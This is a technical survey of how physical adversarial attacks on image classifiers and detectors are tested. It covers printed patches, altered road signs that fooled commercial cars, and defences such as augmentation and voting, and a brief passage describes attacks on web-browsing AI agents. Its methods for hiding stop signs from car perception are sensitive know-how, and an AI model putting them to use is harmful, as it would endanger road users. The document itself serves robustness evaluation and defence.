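*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 papers and concluded that the field still needed a uniform test criterion. Recent papers still devise their own protocols, though some are more careful. *VIPA* (2026), which presents an attack that projects patterns onto objects, tests it only from viewpoints not used in optimisation, shows every competing attack from each of those viewpoints, and publishes the camera parameters of 20 test views for one scene.

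The ISO draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, applies to neural networks in general, and by June 2026 ISO had registered it as a final draft for formal approval. It requires organisations to describe the intended domain of use and the changes the system should withstand. They must test each change separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. They must also justify a pass threshold before the test. Fixing the threshold in advance is especially useful here because a tester who has seen the results can usually find some measure that the system passes.

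The draft lets the organisation set the threshold, so a pass means little without the details of the test. The list below shows what a report should state, using an imaginary test of stickers on road signs as an example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The detector reports no stop sign |
| Transformation set | Yaw up to 60° either way, 3 to 30 m, daylight |
| Probabilities | Angles and distances drawn from a log of 40 ordinary drives |
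| Number of draws | 300 new views per sign, none used in optimisation |
| Search method | Grid of 2° by 1 m, then finer steps around the worst point for each sign |
| Unit of counting | Each approach counts once; per-frame rates given separately |
| Untouched-object baseline | The same views with a bare sign, and with a random-noise sticker |
| Spread across objects | The rate for each of 12 signs, with the mean and the lowest |

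## Predicting success in the physical world

A tester with a simulated success rate usually wants to know how a printed patch or object would perform in front of a real camera. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether an attacker gets a stronger physical object by optimising for the average or for the least favourable transformations. The other is whether the simulated average or the simulated worst view comes closer to the rate measured on the real object. A hypothetical example shows that the answers can differ:

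| Object optimised for | Simulated average | Simulated worst view | Average in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average (EOT) | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| The least favourable view (max-min) | 80% | 65% | 75% |

Here the max-min objective produces the stronger real object, but the simulated average predicts physical success better for both objects. Its errors are 20 and 5 points, compared with 30 and 10 for the worst view.

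### The printed turtle and baseball

The best-known physical test of EOT used two 3D-printed objects: the turtle discussed earlier, with the target label "rifle", and a baseball, with the target label "espresso". Athalye and colleagues took 100 photographs of each:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

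Many of the other wrong labels were related to the target. The turtle's most common labels after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was often classified as "coffee" or "bakery". Counting any weapon label as a success would therefore put the turtle's success rate above 82%.

The mean success rate in simulation, 83.4%, is not a reliable measure of how well simulation predicted the physical results, even though it is close to the printed turtle's success rate and far from the baseball's. The mean covers ten simulated models, including a turtle and a baseball, with 20 target labels for each. Athalye and colleagues optimised the printed objects over a wider distribution of transformations and give no simulated score for the two textures they printed.

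Two printed objects are also too few to reveal a gap, because the simulated results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. The baseball is only about one standard deviation below the simulated mean. The two objects average 70.5%, 13 points below that mean, but the average of two randomly chosen textures would typically differ from it by about 15 points. The results are therefore compatible with either no loss from printing or a large one.

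Another problem is that the photographs seem to have differed from the simulated poses. Athalye and colleagues walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and they explicitly decline to call the resulting viewpoints random. In their control, the classifier recognised the unaltered prints nearly every time, but the unaltered simulated objects in only 68.8% of poses. The photographer may have avoided awkward angles, or these two objects may be easier to recognise than the other eight. Real photographs may also suit the classifier better than simple renderings.

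Both objects failed by the standard of an attacker who needs success from every view, because the classifier labeled some photographs of each correctly. One caption in the paper describes the turtle as classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", but the paper's own count contradicts this.

### Printed objects from MaxOT and EOT

Miao and colleagues compared the two kinds of objective. They randomly chose 50 objects altered with MaxOT, which searches for several bad transformations, and the EOT versions of the same objects. They printed all 100, scanned them with a 3D scanner and ran the PointNet classifier on the scans.

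| Method | Simulated success | Printed and scanned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 72.36% | −3.84 points |
| MaxOT | 82.50% | 80.12% | −2.38 points |

MaxOT produced the stronger attack both in simulation, by 6.3 points, and after printing, by 7.8 points. This is the most direct evidence here of which objective makes a better physical object, but it is limited.

If each of the 50 objects were counted once, the success rate would have to be a multiple of 2%, so neither 72.36% nor 80.12% would be possible. Each object must have contributed several results, perhaps from repeated scans or from different random samples of the scanned points. The description of the physical test doesn't include how many results each object contributed. Repeated measurements make the rate for each object more precise, but there are still only 50 objects to generalise from.

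MaxOT's lead of 7.8 points corresponds to about four objects. If each object counts once, the most favourable case for MaxOT is that it succeeded on every object where EOT did, plus four more. Even then, four differences in the same direction would arise by chance one time in eight. The simulations make the printed result more persuasive, since MaxOT led on all three classifiers, but Miao and colleagues tested printed objects on only one of them.

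The table gives even less evidence about which method's simulated score is more reliable. The simulated rates cover the whole set of objects, and the rate in a random sample of 50 would typically differ from an overall rate of 76% by about 6 points. The drops of 3.8 and 2.4 points are both smaller than that.

A 3D scan is also an easier physical test than a photograph in some respects. It records shape, so ink colours, lighting and a camera's colour processing don't affect it. Miao and colleagues attribute the small losses to the smooth surfaces of their objects, since spikes and folds disturb the scanner. EOT and MaxOT were both run with the same limit on changes in curvature, which keeps the surfaces smooth, so this limit may contribute more to the close match than the choice of method.

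### Why the worst view is harder to predict

Miao and colleagues report a single rate for each method, so their experiment can't show whether the average or the worst view better predicts physical success. A rough calculation gives some idea of what to expect.

Suppose an object's true success rate is 70% in each of ten views, and the simulation's estimate for each view has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of the ten estimates is typically off by only 3 points because the errors largely cancel. The lowest estimate is about 55% on average because it comes from the view with the most pessimistic error. With 100 views, it would be about 45%. A more thorough search for the worst view can therefore make the forecast worse if the simulation doesn't become more accurate.

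The same thing happens to measurements. If the true rate is 70% in every view and a tester takes 20 photographs in each of the ten views, the lowest measured rate will be about 54% on average.

Errors that affect every view in the same way don't cancel. If dull printing lowers the attack's score by 20 points in each view, the predicted average and minimum are both 20 points too high.

Yuan and Zhang's flat simulation came close to the overall success rate in their matched photographs but was badly wrong for close, oblique views. A tester who used it to find the worst view would have had no reason to suspect those angles. This is some evidence that a fairly crude simulation can predict average success, but that predicting the worst case requires accuracy in the particular views where the attack is weak.

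### What simple simulations leave out

#### REAP: simple and realistic road signs

The *REAP* benchmark shows how much a simulation's realism can matter. It digitally adds patches to photographs of more than 14,000 real traffic signs. Its creators compared a version that groups the signs by shape and size with a simpler simulation. The simpler one pastes a clean drawing of a sign, rotated by up to 15 degrees, onto a random background.

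They counted a success when a detector found the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. The table gives average success against three detectors:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, simple | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, simple | DINO, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
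| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple simulation gave scores 13 to 50 points higher than the realistic test in every case. Because the size of the overestimate varied, a tester couldn't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The simulation also failed to rank sign shapes in the same order as the realistic test, so it didn't reliably show which shapes were especially vulnerable.

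One complication is that each column used its own patches. The researchers optimised the patches for the simple test inside the simple simulation and the others on real images, so the table doesn't follow the same patch from one test to the other. They did run that comparison on detectors trained to resist patches, using the smallest size:

| Detector trained to resist patches | Simple patch, simple test | Simple patch, realistic test | Realistic patch, realistic test |
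|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 43.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 73.4% | 12.2% | 17.7% |

Optimising patches on realistic images recovered only a few points, so those made with the simple simulation were only a little weaker. The simulation's main fault was that its score was a poor predictor. The two questions at the start of the section clearly have different answers here.

*REAP* is more realistic, but its scores aren't physical measurements because the patches it scores are all digital. To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the patch's corner positions and pixel values with those in the rendered version. A close pixel match is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a detector will respond to both images in the same way.

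#### A printed patch under real light

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) changed the conditions around a printed patch and then imitated those changes digitally. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room, and added a patch meant to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding any of them.

| Condition | Printed patch | Digital patch |
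|---|---|---|
| Tilt away from the camera | works up to about 40° | same limit, stronger effect |
| Rotation in the picture plane | fails beyond about 20° | same limit, stronger effect |
| Brightness | fails when the picture is overexposed | works over the whole range |
| Hue, on a 360° colour wheel | fails between about 200° and 300° | slight disturbances between 150° and 200° |

The geometry largely agreed, but the colours and brightness didn't, partly because of overexposure. A camera can distinguish two parts of a pattern with brightness values of 100 and 150. Under three times as much light, they would reach 300 and 450, but the camera records both as 255, its maximum, so the difference between them disappears. Schack and colleagues fixed the exposure time so that overexposure could occur. A camera that adjusts its exposure automatically might avoid it.

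Coloured light is hard to imitate for a related reason. Under a blue lamp, red ink and black ink can both look nearly black. Shifting the hue of an ordinary photograph changes the red to another colour but leaves it distinct from the black.

The paper's most prominent figure is a discrepancy of up to 64% between the results for printed and digital patches. It comes from one colour of light, after the researchers had trained a small network to match the digital colours to the real scene. The detector's mean average precision, where a lower value means a stronger patch, was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one. The difference of 0.26 is about 64% of the printed patch's score but 186% of the digital patch's, so the two scores are more informative than either percentage. Some of the difference may not be due to the patch, because digital hue changes also made the detector's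 own performance fluctuate.

The experiment used one indoor scene, and these results come from one patch. Schack and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test weather, outdoor light or movement. The results are good evidence that matching a few colour settings can fail badly, but they don't show how large the error typically is.

#### Geometry for the attack, lighting for the forecast

The lighting results need not conflict with Yuan and Zhang's finding that random geometric changes gave nearly the full benefit of EOT across viewing angles. That finding is about which transformations an attacker should include when making a patch, whereas the lighting results are about what a tester needs to predict how well the patch will work.

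In *REAP*, adding random colour changes while optimising the small patch left Faster R-CNN's miss rate almost unchanged, at 15.5% to 16.1% compared with 15.4% without them. But leaving realistic lighting out of the test raised attack success by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF. Simplifying the geometry had a much smaller effect. A tester therefore shouldn't drop an effect from the evaluation just because it made little difference during optimisation.

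### Tests on real cars

A car adds another source of error, because its recognition system is rarely the one on which the attacker optimised the sign.

#### Speed-limit signs on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the sign recognition of one production car without access to its software. They made about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs with a form of EOT and showed them on a television screen. They photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, then labelled the photographs with a classifier they hadn't used to make the signs.

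About 100 signs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the original sign correctly. The researchers chose some of these to print, partly by how visible the changes were. They placed the printed signs around a test track and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and the successful ones did so on almost every lap.

This shows that signs optimised on one system can consistently fool a real car. But the 40% is a share of preselected signs, so it isn't the chance that an arbitrary altered sign will work. It is also measured per sign, whereas most other physical tests measure success per photograph or frame.

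Preselection also inflates the screen scores. Suppose all 1,500 signs worked in 80% of views, and the researchers tested each in 28 independent views, the number in one example they show. A sign would need 26 successes to pass the 90% threshold. About 6% of the signs, or roughly 90, would pass by luck, and their scores would overstate how well they work. The real candidates surely varied in quality, so luck was probably a smaller factor, but scoring the selected signs on a second set of photographs would have removed this inflation.

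The definition of success also matters. Morgulis and colleagues counted it as a failure when the car ignored the sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign can be sensible, and as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute.

#### Thirty combinations on four commercial cars

In the study of commercial cars discussed earlier, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested attacks meant to hide a sign, so an attack succeeded if the car displayed nothing. They reproduced three published attacks, each optimised on two detectors, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

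The systems detected the unaltered signs on every run. Two of the 30 combinations hid the altered sign on all three runs, and the other 28 never hid it. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against detectors other than the one each attack was designed for.

| Attack | Original result | Reproduced result | Original result on other detectors | Successful combinations in cars |
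|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE had by far the best published results on other detectors, but it was the only attack that never fooled a car. RP2 had the worst published results, but it fooled one car every time. There were too few successes to show that RP2 is the better attack on cars in general, but the published rates were a poor guide to these tests.

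Wang, Xie and colleagues followed the original SIB set-up as closely as they could, but their reproduction scored 24 points higher. If two laboratories can differ this much on nominally the same attack, a gap of 10 or 20 points between one paper's simulation and another's physical test is weak evidence that printing made the attack less effective.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. A combination that failed all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The overall result is more informative because it covers 90 runs.

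Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs may be a major reason for the low success rate. This is plausible for the three cars that had such a memory, since a single detection defeats a hiding attack. But all 18 runs against the fourth car, which had no such memory, also failed, and both successful combinations were against a car that had one. Memory therefore can't be the whole explanation, and differences between the attacked detectors and the cars' own systems probably matter at least as much.

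The slow test speed may have made the sign harder to hide than it would be on a road. The cars approached at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which took around 22 seconds. At 25 mph, the approach would take less than 5 seconds, giving the car far fewer chances to detect the sign.

### Simulated and physical scores side by side

A small physical test can miss a gap between simulated and physical success rates. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studies printed decals on vehicles seen from almost directly above. The success rate was 12.1% in simulation, and the physical test could establish only that the rate was no higher than 13.3%, the same limit that zero successes in 21 independent trials would give at 95% confidence. The paper rightly concludes that the sample is too small to reveal a gap. If the true physical rate were half the simulated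 one, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 190 independent trials.

The physical test used a die-cast model car under indoor lighting. The model matched a real vehicle in the share of the surface covered, the apparent size and the image resolution. The setup couldn't reproduce a full-size vehicle's surface, the air between the vehicle and the camera, or the movement of an aircraft.

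The table brings together the tests that have both a simulated or digital score and a physical one:

| Test | Simulated or digital | Physical | How well matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 3D objects | 83.4% | turtle 82%, baseball 59% | different textures and views |
| Miao and colleagues, EOT | 76.2% | 72.4% | printed objects are a random subset |
| Miao and colleagues, MaxOT | 82.5% | 80.1% | printed objects are a random subset |
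| Yuan and Zhang, flat warping | 51.7% | 45.3% | same patches and camera positions |
| Yuan and Zhang, 3D reconstruction | 46.0% | 45.3% | same patches and camera positions |
| Schack and colleagues, coloured light (precision, lower is stronger) | 0.14 | 0.40 | same scene, digitally matched colours |
| *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* | 12.1% | at most 13.3% | scale model indoors |

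Physical attacks were usually weaker than simulated ones, but the drop ranged from less than a point to most of the effect. Results from the best-matched photographs, those of Yuan and Zhang, closely match the better of their two simulations. A fixed discount, such as taking 20 points off every simulated score, therefore seems unlikely to be accurate.

None of these tests clearly reports a simulated worst-view score alongside a physical one, so we can't tell from them whether the average or the worst case better predicts physical success. The argument for using the average to predict average success rests mainly on the arithmetic above and on Yuan and Zhang's photographs.

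### Separating the causes of a gap

When a physical test disappoints, the tester may have used the wrong objective, the wrong views, the wrong physics or the wrong recognition system. Comparing only the first simulation with the final drive mixes all of these. Changing one thing at a time separates them, as in this hypothetical test of a patch that hides a road sign:

| What the tester measures | Success rate | Cause of the drop from the row above |
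|---|---|---|
| Simulated average, all views equally likely | 90% | |
| Same simulation, views weighted by a log of real drives | 80% | wrong probabilities |
| Photographs of the printed patch in those views | 60% | missing physics |
| Same photographs, labelled by the car's own detector | 20% | different detector |
| Complete approaches in the car | 5% | tracking and memory |

In this example, printing, lighting and camera effects together reduced success by 20 percentage points, while the change of detector reduced it by 40. Someone who saw only the 90% and the 5% might instead blame the printer for the drop. The last row also counts whole approaches, while the other rows count views.

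An error from using the wrong objective or measure is the easiest to correct, because the tester can recalculate the result from the same photographs. For example, RP2's result dropped from 57% per frame to a calculated 7% per approach with no change to the printing or camera.

Both objectives miss physical effects that are absent from the transformation set. A max-min search over rotations may find the patch's weakest angle, but it won't show that the patch fails under a blue lamp if the set contains no coloured light. If the tester adds realistic coloured light to the set, either objective can cover it.

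Photographing the patch on a screen helps separate the effects of camera processing from those of printing, because it involves the lens, sensor and camera software but no ink or paper. If the attack works on the screen but fails in print under similar lighting, the printed colours are the likely cause. This comparison works best in moderate indoor light, since a screen emits its own light and doesn't respond to sunlight as paper does.

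### What a matched experiment would need

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises physical tests that report only isolated successes, because such results don't show where a patch stops working. A fair comparison of EOT and max-min would need to test patches under a wider range of conditions.

Both methods should attack the same objects, with the same target labels, the same limit on visible change and the same amount of computation. Each object then has an EOT version and a max-min version, so differences between objects largely cancel in the comparison. The tester should also include an unaltered copy and a copy with a random pattern, the controls described earlier.

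The camera positions should be fixed before anyone sees a result. For each position, the tester simulates the view, photographs the real object from there, and runs the same classifier on both images. Yuan and Zhang recommend keeping one finished patch fixed while the view changes, because optimising a new patch for each view would measure something else. Lighting should be treated the same way as position. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses footage of printed patches in sunlight and shade, on parked and moving vehicles, from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Recording such conditions for every frame would let a tester report results separately for each condition instead of giving only a single average.

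The number of objects matters more than the number of photographs of each. Suppose the true difference between the two methods is 8 points, about the size of MaxOT's lead after printing, and varies between objects with a standard deviation of 25 points. The tester would then need about 77 pairs of objects for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Taking thousands of photographs of two objects can't make up for having too few objects, since it would only measure those two very precisely.

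To find out which simulated score predicts physical results better, the tester should calculate both the average and the worst-view score for every object before photographing it, then compare each with the same score measured from the photographs. It also helps to check whether each simulated score ranks the objects correctly, because a score that is always 15 points too high can still show which attack is stronger.

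Measuring the success rate in the worst physical view takes two sets of photographs. The tester can use the first set to find the view with the lowest success rate and the second to measure the rate in that view. If the same photographs are used for both, a rate that is low by chance in one view will make the worst case look worse than it is.

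## What each objective tells a defender

A defender can try to make a classifier more reliable by training it on transformed images or by combining its predictions over several transformed copies of each input. Either defence can raise average accuracy while leaving worst-case accuracy almost unchanged, so whether a tester finds the defence effective depends on which accuracy they measure.

### Training on random and on worst-of-10 transformations

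Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the same transformations they used in their tests, rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10%. Random augmentation applies one random transformation to a picture each time the network trains on it. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of the picture and trains the network on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Unaltered | One random draw | Grid search |
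|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation greatly improved both average-case and worst-case results. The augmented network did as well on randomly transformed pictures as on unaltered ones, but the grid search still made it mislabel about a third of the pictures it had labelled correctly. A defender who ran only the average-case test could wrongly conclude that rotations and shifts were no longer a problem.

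On ImageNet, augmentation raised accuracy under random transformations by 5 points but grid accuracy by only 1.5. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 points, which hides some of its benefit. Of the pictures each network labelled correctly when unaltered, the grid search found a transformation that caused an error for 59% with standard training, 50% with augmentation and 31% with worst-of-10 training. The paper doesn't explain why augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures when worst-of-10 training, which also uses transformed pictures, did not.

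#### What the network learns from

Suppose a network mislabels a picture under 5% of the allowed transformations. In 100 passes through the training data, random augmentation uses a failing transformation about 5 times. In the other 95 passes the network gets the label right, so the loss is small and the network learns little. Ten random draws include at least one failing transformation about 40% of the time, so worst-of-10 training can use a failing transformation in about 40 of the 100 passes.

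With the extra draws, training takes roughly six times as long as usual, according to Engstrom and colleagues, because each update needs ten runs of the network and one gradient calculation instead of one of each. Searching the full grid for every update would take almost 400 times as long as usual, if a gradient calculation takes as long as a run.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. In this example, training an augmented network for six times as long would expose it to the failing transformations about 30 times, which is fairly close to 40. Engstrom and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal training time, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point gap on ImageNet comes from choosing hard transformations.

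With worst-of-10 training, widening the training range to 40 degrees and 13% shifts raised grid accuracy over the original range from 69.2% to 71.2% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 52.8% to 50.2% on ImageNet.

### Robustness to one change rarely carries over to another

Adversarial training, a common defence against pixel perturbations, trains the network on pictures that an attacker has altered within a pixel limit. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether it also helps against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy rose only from 2.8% to 6.0%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.6% to 80.2%. On MNIST, grid accuracy fell from 26.0% to 1.2%.

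Adversarial training didn't help because it teaches the network to ignore much smaller pixel changes than a shift causes. Moving a white digit by one pixel turns some pixels along its edge from black to white, a change of up to 255 brightness steps, and the training provides no examples of what a shifted digit looks like. This doesn't explain why the MNIST network got *worse*. Nearly all of the extra damage involved shifts. Accuracy under the worst shift alone fell from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy under the worst rotation alone hardly changed.

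Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, found a similar limit for 3D point clouds. They retrained ten networks to give an object and its rotated, noisy or partly hidden versions similar internal representations, then tested them on a separate set of 15 kinds of damage. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.5 points on hidden parts and 13.4 points on simulated laser-scanner effects, but the gains did not extend to kinds of damage unlike those in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise notes that image defences built for one nuisance generally exploit that nuisance's properties and don't generalise to others.

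A defender should therefore test every kind of change that matters in use.

### Noise training scored on both measures

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 229 trained networks on both average and worst-case robustness. Their benchmark covers small pixel changes, not rotations, but it shows how far the two scores can diverge. They conclude that adversarial training improves average robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at the average.

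That conclusion depends on which pictures each score covers. The average score covers only pictures that the network labels correctly before any noise is added, while the worst-case score covers all pictures. To make the scores comparable, the table multiplies the average scores by the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, which assumes that noise never corrects an error. The network is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the noise changes each pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range.

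| Training | Unaltered | Correct under random noise | Correct in at least 99% of noisy versions | Correct under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 93.3% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Mean of the worst fraction | 89.9% | 88.7% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

By this measure, the adversarially trained network's average accuracy was about 10 points lower than the noise-trained network's. It also did worse on the tail measure in the fourth column. When the noise was four times as strong, the adversarially trained network did better, classifying 80% of images correctly compared with 66% for the noise-trained one. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice if the operator expects heavy noise or a deliberate attack, but not for mild noise alone.

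The network trained on the mean of the worst fraction also shows that a weak search can overstate robustness. Its accuracy was 33% under one standard 20-step gradient attack and 0% under another.

### Voting over transformed copies

Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining. The program makes several random copies of the input, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and takes the most common label. The table shows grid accuracy with and without the vote:

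| Training | MNIST, single | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, vote | ImageNet, single | ImageNet, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 18.8% | 2.8% | 7.9% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| Random augmentation, 30° | 95.8% | 95.3% | 58.9% | 69.7% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
| Worst-of-10, 30° | 97.3% | 97.0% | 69.2% | 77.3% | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| Worst-of-10, 40° | 97.9% | 98.5% | 71.2% | 81.5% | 50.2% | 56.2% |

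Voting combined with worst-of-10 training gave the best grid accuracy on all three collections. But voting made the standard MNIST network worse, because it amplifies the most common prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports the same effect for randomised purification, where adding runs raises accuracy on images that most runs classify correctly and lowers it on images that most runs misclassify. If each copy has a 70% chance of getting the right label, a majority vote over 11 independent copies is right 92% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the vote is right only 25% of the time.

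The range of training angles probably matters too. If an attacker has already turned a digit by 30 degrees, the vote may include copies turned by 45 degrees, which a network trained only up to 30 has never seen. This would explain why voting helped the 40-degree worst-of-10 networks more than the 30-degree ones on every collection.

Voting can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, though it raised the 30-degree worst-of-10 network's from 91.3% to 93.4%. It therefore makes sense to train on transformations before adding a vote.

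A worst-case search can make a voting system look less reliable than it is if the system draws new copies of the picture for each vote. If the vote gives the wrong label once in a thousand tries at every grid point, a search over 775 points will find at least one error for 54% of pictures. The tester should therefore repeat the vote many times at each failing transformation to distinguish rare errors from transformations that always fail. Rare errors still count if the attacker can keep trying, but they should be counted as rare.

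### Straightening the picture before classification

Canonicalisation is an alternative to voting. A program searches for the rotation that makes the input look most like ordinary training pictures, applies it, and classifies the result. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures turned to one of eight angles. Accuracy was 72.0% with augmentation alone, 72.1% with canonicalisation alone and 73.2% with both.

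*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain on ImageNet objects pasted at random angles onto new backgrounds. Canonicalization raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%, while averaging its predictions over transformed copies raised it to 54.9%.

These are average scores. If straightening always worked, every rotated version of a picture would give the classifier the same input, and the average and worst case would be equal. But the search can settle on a wrong angle, and an attacker who controls the rotation can look for the angles where it does. The average doesn't show how many pictures have such an angle. With only eight angles, a tester could find out from the same results by counting the pictures the classifier gets right at all eight.

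Straightening can also harm pictures that were already upright. Lindner and colleagues reduce this problem with a gate that allows straightening only when a picture looks unusual. A worst-case test of such a system should include rotated pictures that the gate leaves uncorrected.

### Why a random defence needs an averaging attacker

A system that rotates every image by a random angle looks robust if the attacker tunes a perturbation for one particular angle. An attacker can instead average over the distribution of angles, so a fair test has to do the same.

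Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this a general warning in 2018, showing in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that some defences appear robust only because they give attackers useless or noisy gradients. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, averaging over the randomness has since become the standard way to test defences with noisy gradients, though researchers still disagree about the details.

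*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) gives an example from AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. Adding random noise to each page kept accuracy at 39.6% when the attacker didn't know about the defence. When the attacker knew about it and averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 12.1% (error range 5% to 20%). The attack averaged only two draws per step, so averaging more might lower accuracy further.

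Averaging also works without gradients. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested an attacker who can only submit images and read the scores, and repeats each query up to ten times to average out the randomness. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and about 70% against two others. The paper reports that its own competing defence held up better, so an independent test of that claim would be useful.

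#### Adding adversarial training to random transformations

The earlier tests by Sitawarin and colleagues showed that ordinary averaging can itself be too weak, since a better attack reduced one defence from 71% accuracy to 6%. They then tried to repair the defence by training it on adversarial pictures:

| Defence | Imagenette, unaltered | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked |
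|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training without randomness | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |

The repair helped on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues think the training attack was too weak, because it took only 50 steps while their full attack was still improving after a thousand. On both datasets, the network without randomness withstood attacks better.

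Training against an averaged attack has worked in a simpler system. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that averages its predictions over nine fixed crops of a digit. Training on perturbations that worked against all the crops together raised accuracy under attack from 93.2% to 95.7%, while training on perturbations made for each crop separately raised it only to 93.4%. The researchers suggest that attacks on single crops pull the network in conflicting directions. It therefore seems best to train against an attack on the whole system, including any averaging or voting it does.

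#### One defence, three scores

The reported accuracy also depends on how the tester summarises the results of a randomised system. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a purification defence for 100 steps. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the last 50 steps, its lowest value was 21.9%, and estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. The lowest value is partly due to chance, since accuracy varied from step to step. A defender may therefore see the same system reported as "28% robust" in one paper and "14% robust" in another.

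### Choosing a test

For routine failures, the tester should average over a measured distribution of views. When a machine sorts parcels by size class, for example, no one gains from tilting a parcel, and a mistake only sends it round the belt again. The operator mainly needs to know how many mistakes to expect each day, which a worst-case search can't provide.

A worst-case search is necessary when someone can choose the view, as at the recognition gate described earlier. It also makes sense without an attacker if a single error could injure someone.

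Tail measures suit cases where nobody chooses the view and a single error is tolerable but repeated failure on the same object is not. On a production line with a hundred products, an average error of 1% could come entirely from one product that the camera always misreads. Measuring accuracy on the worst few products would reveal this. Searching for the single worst view wouldn't help much, because it would count an occasional failure the same as a constant one.

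### A worked acceptance test

Suppose a parcel centre wants a classifier to recognise hazard labels, such as "flammable". Guide rails limit rotation to 30 degrees. The centre handles 1,000 hazard labels a day and has staff to deal with ten misread ones, so it can accept a routine error rate of 1%. Some senders would like to avoid the surcharge for hazardous goods and could stick the label on at a chosen angle, so it also needs a worst-case check. It sets these limits before testing:

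| Check | Highest acceptable rate | Sample | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in a view drawn from the centre's own log | 1% | 2,000 parcels, one view each | 12 |
| Any allowed rotation or shift causes an error | 5% | 400 parcels, full search | 12 |
| Wrong label in more than a tenth of logged views | 2% | the same 400 parcels | 3 |

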